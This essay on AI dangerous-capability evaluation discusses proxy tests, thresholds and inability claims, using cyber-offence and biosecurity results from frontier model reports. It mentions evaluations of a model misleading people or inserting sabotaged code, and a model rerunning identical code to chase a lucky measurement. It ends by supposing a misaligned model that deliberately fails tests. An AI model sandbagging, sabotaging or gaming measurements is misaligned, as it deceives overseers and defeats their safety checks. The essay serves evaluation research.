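Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra other than FrontierCyber show how much can depend on the choice of proxy. Its Atomic Challenges are short, single-objective tasks that cover attacks on simulated networks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and evasion (avoiding detection by security tools). Its CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a long, multistage attack. The table gives average success rates from Irregular's report on Astra and its *Model Evaluation* of an earlier model, GPT-5.2-Codex.

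| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack | 79% | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 80% | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 49% | 51% | 52% |
| Long scenarios | 0% | 27% | 59% |

In an earlier report, Irregular scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 98%, 91% and 56% on the three kinds of short task, so differences of a few points between reports mean little.

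Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, whereas OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* says that GPT-5.2-Codex didn't reach High in cybersecurity. Yet the two performed about equally well on evasion. An evaluator using only evasion, with a pass mark of 60%, would have made the same inability claim about all three models. Under the all-must-fail rule, the claim about Astra would have been blocked by its perfect scores in the other two domains.

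Astra solved 20 of the 22 short challenges at least once. The two it never solved must have been evasion tasks, because it always succeeded in the other two domains. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved all 22 at least once in its earlier test. The lack of progress could reflect a real weakness or something about the tasks, and the averages don't show which.

Evasion is reasonable to test, since Irregular says that GPT-5.2-Codex's low score limits its use where avoiding discovery is critical. But an attacker may not need to stay hidden for long, and a 52% success rate still shows some ability to evade detection. Two independent attempts would have a 77% chance of at least one success, although being caught the first time could put the defenders on alert.

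The other short tasks have the opposite weakness. With a pass mark of 75%, GPT-5.2-Codex would have passed both network attack and vulnerability research, which would have blocked an inability claim even though the model completed none of the long scenarios. The agent setup may have caused some of those failures, though, and Irregular says it may need to try other setups to find the upper limit of what the model can do.

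### The cost of more proxies

Each added proxy makes it more likely that a harmless model will pass at least one, which would block a valid inability claim. Suppose a model that can't do the harmful step has a 20% chance of passing each proxy, independently. The chance that it passes at least one is 49% with three proxies and 89% with ten. Going from three to ten would therefore block many more valid claims, but if β is 0.1, it would lower the chance of missing a capable model only from 2.6% to 2.0%.

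Evaluators could allow one pass out of three, which would cut the chance of blocking a valid claim from 49% to about 10%. But the chance of missing a capable model would rise from 0.8% to about 10%, even if the proxies' misses had no common cause. That is a bad trade when the harm is severe, particularly since a developer whose claim is blocked can still rely on safeguards.

Each proxy also needs its own pass mark. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (2024), David Duvenaud described working with a team at Anthropic that tried to specify how much hacking, planning and social engineering skill a model would need, in combination, before they should worry about hacking. He said that combining the thresholds "became really a big mess" and that they felt unable to defend the result.

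One problem with fixed thresholds is that they ignore how one skill can make up for another. Under the all-must-fail rule, evaluators don't have to define a dangerous combination of skills, but they still have to decide what score counts as a pass. Astra's 52% on evasion could be a pass or a failure, depending on where they set the threshold.

After months of work, the Anthropic team switched to four tests in more realistic settings. In one, the model tries to lead a person to the wrong decision without arousing suspicion, and in another it tries to insert sabotaged code into a code base. The team measured success over small numbers of interactions, simulated the hundreds of thousands that might occur in a year of use, and worked backwards to a threshold. Duvenaud thought this was an improvement but said the team still couldn't determine exactly where to set the thresholds.

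### All-must-fail or a weighted score

Evaluators could instead compare a weighted sum of the proxy results with a single threshold. Strength in one skill could then offset weakness in another, and one lucky pass needn't block a claim. If the two-parameter item response model is correct, a sum of passes weighted by each task's discrimination contains all the information in the results about an AI model's ability.

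But the outcome can depend on the weights. With equal weights, Astra's averages on the three kinds of short task give a score of 84%. Giving evasion half the total weight lowers the score to 76%. If the threshold were 80%, Astra would count as capable under the first set of weights but incapable under the second, despite its perfect scores in two domains.

A common cause of failure can also lower the total score enough to obscure a pass. Suppose a capable model passes one of three equally weighted proxies and fails the other two because of a missing display. It scores 33%, so evaluators using a 50% threshold would wrongly conclude that it lacks the capability. Requiring all three proxies to fail would prevent this error.

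Passes and failures are rarely equally informative, though a weighted score treats them as if they were. A model is very unlikely to solve a capture-the-flag challenge by luck, but it can fail one for many reasons unrelated to its skill. This favours the all-must-fail rule for claims that a model lacks a capability. A weighted score is better for tracking how quickly models are approaching a danger level, which matters because evaluators can't test constantly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the usual precaution of setting the pass condition so that a model meets it some months, or some amount of computing power, before reaching the dangerous level.

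A weighted score is sometimes stricter than the all-must-fail rule. If a model succeeds on 45% of the tasks in each of three proxies, and the pass mark for each is 50%, it fails all three and the rule permits an inability claim. Its weighted score would also be 45%, so a threshold of 40% would block the claim. Evaluators worried about such near misses can require a model to fail every proxy and also keep its weighted score below a threshold, though this will block more claims about harmless models.

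## Deciding whether the results support an inability claim

When a model fails every proxy in a varied set, evaluators must still decide whether those failures are enough to support an inability claim. The decision depends on several thresholds. Evaluators should set these before they test the model, because someone who already knows the results can usually find thresholds that give the answer they want.

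### Rules to set before testing

Most of the rules follow from the largest chance of being wrong that the developer will accept. Suppose this limit is 5%. Before testing, the evaluators think there is a 30% chance that the model can do the harmful step, and they expect an incapable model to fail all three proxies 90% of the time. If a capable model fails all three with probability *m*, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model is capable after it has failed them all:

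0.3*m* / (0.3*m* + 0.7 × 0.9).

This stays below 5% only if *m* is below about 11%, so that is the maximum exception rate. Since *m* is a share of capable models, the evaluators have to check it on the panel models that passed the stand-in. They would need 26 such models, all independent and with no exceptions, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 11%. If the limit were 1%, the maximum exception rate would be 2.1%, and they would need 140 models. So far, AISI has reported only two models that can break into its hardest simulated network.

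The stand-in also needs to be harder than the proxies by some margin, because attackers may elicit more from the model than the evaluators did. On an item response scale, better elicitation has the same effect as making the harmful step easier, so the evaluators should subtract an allowance for it from the difficulty gap. They can base the allowance on how much the estimated ability of older models rose in the months after release, as people learned to use each one better.

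Three proxies are usually enough if they differ in format, because shared causes of failure limit what a fourth would add. The evaluators should also decide how long the claim will remain valid and what would end it early, such as a new version of the model or an elicitation gain larger than the allowance. If the results don't meet all of these rules, the evaluators don't make the claim.

### An invented case

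Suppose a developer wants to claim that, for the next six months, nobody can get a particular version of its new model to break into a hardened company network without human help. The claim covers the model with its safeguards removed and a budget of $1,000 per attempt. The stand-in is a simulated network with one of the usual defences missing. Twelve of the 40 models in the panel pass it, and each of the 12 passes at least one of the three proxies. The new model fails all three proxies.

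| Rule | Set before testing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proxies | Three, in at least two formats, and the model must fail them all | Met |
| Difficulty margin | At least 1, after an elicitation allowance of 0.8 | 3.1 − 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.4, so met |
| Exception rate | 95% upper bound of 11% or less | No exceptions among 12 gives 22%, so not met |

The 3.1 is the lower end of the interval for the stand-in's difficulty, and the 0.9 is the upper end of the interval for the hardest proxy's difficulty. Twelve capable models are too few to support the inability claim, even though the model failed every test and the panel contained no exceptions.

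The evaluators could have reached the opposite verdict by choosing *m* in another way.

| How the evaluators choose *m* | Value of *m* | Chance that the model is capable |
|---|---|---|
| Each proxy misses 20% of capable models, with no common cause | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| The same, with a tenth of the misses from a common cause | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| The same, with half of the misses from a common cause | 10.1% | 4.6% |
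| Average over all rates, given no exceptions among 12 | 7.1% | 3.3% |
| 95% upper bound from the panel | 22% | 9.5% |

Only the last method puts the chance above 5%. The top three rows assume a miss rate and a share of common causes that nobody has measured. The average, which treats every rate as equally likely beforehand, is a fair best estimate. The upper bound is deliberately pessimistic, which makes sense if the harm is severe, and these evaluators had committed to it. Raising the limit to 10% now would let the claim through at 9.5%, which setting rules in advance is meant to prevent. The developer could instead test at least 14 more capable models, or rely on safeguards and make no inability claim.

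These probabilities also depend on the starting estimate. If the evaluators had begun with a 60% chance that the model was capable, the top three rows would be 1.3%, 4.2% and 14.4%. The probabilities depend, too, on the assumption that an incapable model fails all three proxies 90% of the time. If that figure were 51%, the 4.6% would rise to 7.8%, because failures are weaker evidence when incapable models often pass at least one proxy.

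### How OpenAI decided about GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra

OpenAI made an inability claim about GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI rated Sol below Critical because it could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but couldn't carry out a whole attack on a hardened target by itself. OpenAI reported that in tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but didn't produce a complete, working exploit "under the conditions tested".

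These tests come close to the harmful step, so the claim barely relies on inferring failure at a hard task from failure at an easier one. It depends on elicitation and on whether two browsers can represent the "many hardened real-world critical systems" in the definition of Critical. Irregular found that the same model had discovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities in real targets, including widely used software and mobile devices. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's rating, because Critical requires exploits of every severity across many systems, but it suggests that the model was closer to the threshold than the browser results alone indicate. OpenAI acknowledged that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools. It added safeguards and released the model in phases, so the release didn't depend on the inability claim alone.

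OpenAI couldn't make the same claim for Astra. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability, based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. It was still benchmarking the model. Without waiting for a firmer answer, it restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, extended monitoring to training and evaluation, and paused internal work on the model that didn't yet meet the stricter security requirements.

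If the results break any of the evaluators' rules, the evaluators should no longer treat the model as incapable, even though they haven't shown that it is dangerous. A procedure that allowed only the verdicts "capable" and "incapable" would pressure them to call a model incapable when they were unsure.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, 25 days later. Besides the benchmark results, it reported that Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. The model had also gone from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. These are demonstrations, so they don't depend on a panel or an ordering claim. OpenAI still had to infer from successes against one browser and one operating system, together with the benchmarks, that the model could do this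 to "many" systems. If that inference was wrong, the result was some delay and unnecessary precautions. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and it released the model two days after confirming the rating.

### What Anthropic's capability index can show

Anthropic has used an item response model in a published risk assessment, though not to compare a proxy with a harmful step. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could automate enough AI research to compress two years of progress into one. It built its own version of Epoch AI's capability index from the results of about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks to check whether progress was speeding up.

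The index did show an acceleration. Anthropic fitted one straight line to its earlier models' scores over time and another to its later models' scores. The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on where Anthropic divided the earlier models from the later ones. The range is wide partly because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score uncertain.

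A steeper line doesn't show why progress sped up. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, based on interviews with the people who made the advances. It called this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, although it gave outside reviewers more detail. It also noted that any acceleration leading up to Mythos Preview would have come from earlier models, so the index couldn't measure what Mythos Preview itself would contribute.

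Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold mainly from daily use. Its staff had worked with the model extensively, and the company judged that the model wasn't close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. As an example of the model's shortcomings, Anthropic described a task in which it was asked to make some code faster. The model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to try to get a lucky measurement.

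Proxies could not have supported this claim. Recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated research tasks, and under the all-must-fail rule, a single pass is enough to rule out an inability claim. Anthropic instead argued that the model can't do the job even though it passes the tests. That may well be right, but the evidence is hard for an outsider to check, and the company acknowledged that it was hard to explain the basis for its judgment clearly. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

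### Claims relative to a model already assessed

Seven weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 compared the model with Mythos Preview, which had not crossed the thresholds for automating AI research or for replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 had not crossed them either, because it was no more capable than Mythos Preview.

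Anthropic saved a lot of work in assessing Opus 4.8 by running only automated tests for chemical and biological risks, with no expert red-teaming or trials with human participants. It also didn't repeat its staff survey, and it calculated the model's index score from 11 evaluations instead of the usual 25. Opus 4.8 scored 155.5, between its predecessor Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and Mythos Preview at 158.3.

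The comparison requires ordering the models rather than the tasks, so that Mythos Preview can do everything dangerous that Opus 4.8 can. A lower average score for Opus 4.8 doesn't guarantee this if the models differ in more than one ability. Opus 4.8 did worse than Mythos Preview on seven of nine general life science tasks, tied on one and did better on one. It also scored higher on two of the automated tests for biological risk, and Anthropic explained why it didn't think either result indicated greater danger.

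One of those tests measured whether a model could design DNA that gets past the checks of companies that make it to order. The automatic grader passed Opus 4.8 on seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview on none. Anthropic believed the grader had wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. If so, the test doesn't show which model is more capable. Anthropic chose not to fix the grader because the test concerns known weapons, for which it already applies safeguards by default.

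The other test matters more for the inability claim because it concerns new weapons. Models predicted how well RNA sequences would function. Opus 4.8's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.786 with the true values across all sequences, compared with 0.768 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic then looked at only the top 5% of sequences, because those are the ones a laboratory would make. Opus 4.8 scored −0.029 on these and Mythos Preview scored 0.214.

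The argument for looking at the top sequences is good. But Anthropic added the measure for this assessment, and it reversed an inconvenient result. A reader can't tell whether the company would have looked for a better measure if the original one had favoured Mythos Preview. Choosing the measure beforehand or repeating the comparison on new sequences would have removed the doubt.

The choice of test also affects how far apart two models appear. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 well behind Mythos Preview in cybersecurity, but on one benchmark Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.8% of known vulnerabilities and Mythos Preview 83.1%. When the two had to build complete exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of trials and Mythos Preview in 70.8%. An evaluator who wants to claim that a new model is behind an already assessed one should use tests that separate them as clearly as the exploit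 test does, and decide in advance how large a gap to require.

Any doubt about the older model also applies to a relative claim. If there is a 10% chance that Mythos Preview had crossed a threshold and a 10% chance that Opus 4.8 exceeds Mythos Preview, the chance that at least one premise is false could be as high as 20%. A longer chain of comparisons makes this worse, because each new model can be slightly more capable than the last without anyone noticing. Anthropic avoided a long chain by comparing Opus 4.8 directly with a model that had gone through Anthropic's full set of tests.

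The comparison also has to cover how people will use the models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners but released Opus 4.8 generally, so for Opus 4.8 it also assessed the risks that the model might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions within governments.

### Setting an expiry date

Claims about a model can go out of date even if the model doesn't change, because people find better ways to use it. Developers also keep training models under the same name. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with the earlier version's three of ten. With so few attempts, chance could explain that difference (p = 0.37). But the newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which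 no earlier model had done. An inability claim should therefore name the exact version tested and expire when the developer updates it.

A claim that no available model can do something will usually become outdated sooner. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks leading models can complete, measured in human working time, was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI had revised this to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that newer models then beat the earlier projections.

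Suppose that in November 2025 an evaluator had judged the harmful step to be four times as long as the longest task any model could do, a margin of two doublings. At the old rate that margin would have lasted 16 months, until March 2027, but at the new rate only until around the end of summer 2026. An expiry date based on a trend should use the fastest rate that fits the data, and evaluators should bring it forward if a new estimate is faster.

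AISI's December 2026 results show how suddenly a margin can disappear. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but both Astra models solved it in every completed run. According to Constantin, AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The results are still consistent with a claim that Sol can't break in, but a claim that no OpenAI model can would have been wrong within one generation.

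Claims based on time limits can go out of date even faster. Half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took longer than 42.6 hours, so an evaluator who stopped every run after a day would have recorded at least half of them as failures. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours, and its median cost was $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, about ten weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. By then, a claim that OpenAI's best model usually needs more than a day to break in would have been out of date.

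A developer should stop relying on an inability claim of this kind once it expires, but the expiry doesn't mean that an attack on a real company would succeed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the Zero Energy result doesn't show that someone using the public version could break into a real business.

### The objection that tests can't set an upper bound

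Some researchers doubt that any procedure of this kind can work. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argued that passing a test proves a model has at least that much ability, but failing doesn't prove that it lacks the ability. The evaluators may just not have found the right tools or training, and they have no principled way to tell whether they have.

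Their main example is a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a common type of memory flaw. Other researchers then put better software around the same model, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. An evaluator who had based an inability claim on the original score would have been badly wrong.

Barnett and Thiergart also raise a problem that applies to the all-must-fail rule. A model that narrowly fails tests of every component skill may look safe, but it could learn what it lacks from information in its prompt while doing the task. They doubt that milder abilities always appear before dangerous ones, since a single advance could produce both at once. Results from a panel of older models can't rule out that possibility, which is a reason to test every new model rather than extend an old claim to it.

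The objection is right that no set of failed tests can show that nobody will ever get a model to do something. But a developer deciding whether to release a model for six months needs to know only whether the attackers it expects could get the model to do the harmful step in that time and on a plausible budget. Barnett and Thiergart partly agree, writing that for misuse by people, evaluators need to consider only the capabilities that humans can elicit. They think evaluators could in principle assess this risk if they were better than the attackers at finding what the model can do, for instance because they could fine-tune it or use a version without safety training.

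Barnett and Thiergart also think that current evaluations don't meet this condition. How much this weakens an inability claim depends on how likely it is that the evaluators' elicitation was inadequate. In the invented case, if there is a 50% chance that the elicitation is so poor that any capable model would fail all three proxies, failing them lowers the chance that the model is capable only from 30% to about 19%. If the chance of such poor elicitation is 5%, and the proxies' misses are otherwise independent, failing all three lowers the chance that the model is capable to about 2.7%. Evaluators can estimate the chance of poor elicitation from older models by counting how often someone later got a model to do what earlier testers had said it couldn't. Without such a record, Barnett and Thiergart's objection is hard to answer.

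The claim should also name the attackers it covers. Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to outperform amateurs but not necessarily a state with its own specialists. If anyone can download the model, attackers can fine-tune it as freely as the evaluators did. An expiry date then offers little protection, because the developer can't take the model back when the date arrives. The claim would have to hold against every future improvement in elicitation, and tests can't provide that kind of upper bound.

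A limited claim also doesn't help much when the danger is a misaligned model acting on its own. Such a model might use abilities that no human had managed to bring out, or fail the tests deliberately, so comparing the evaluators' skill with an attacker's would not show what it could do.
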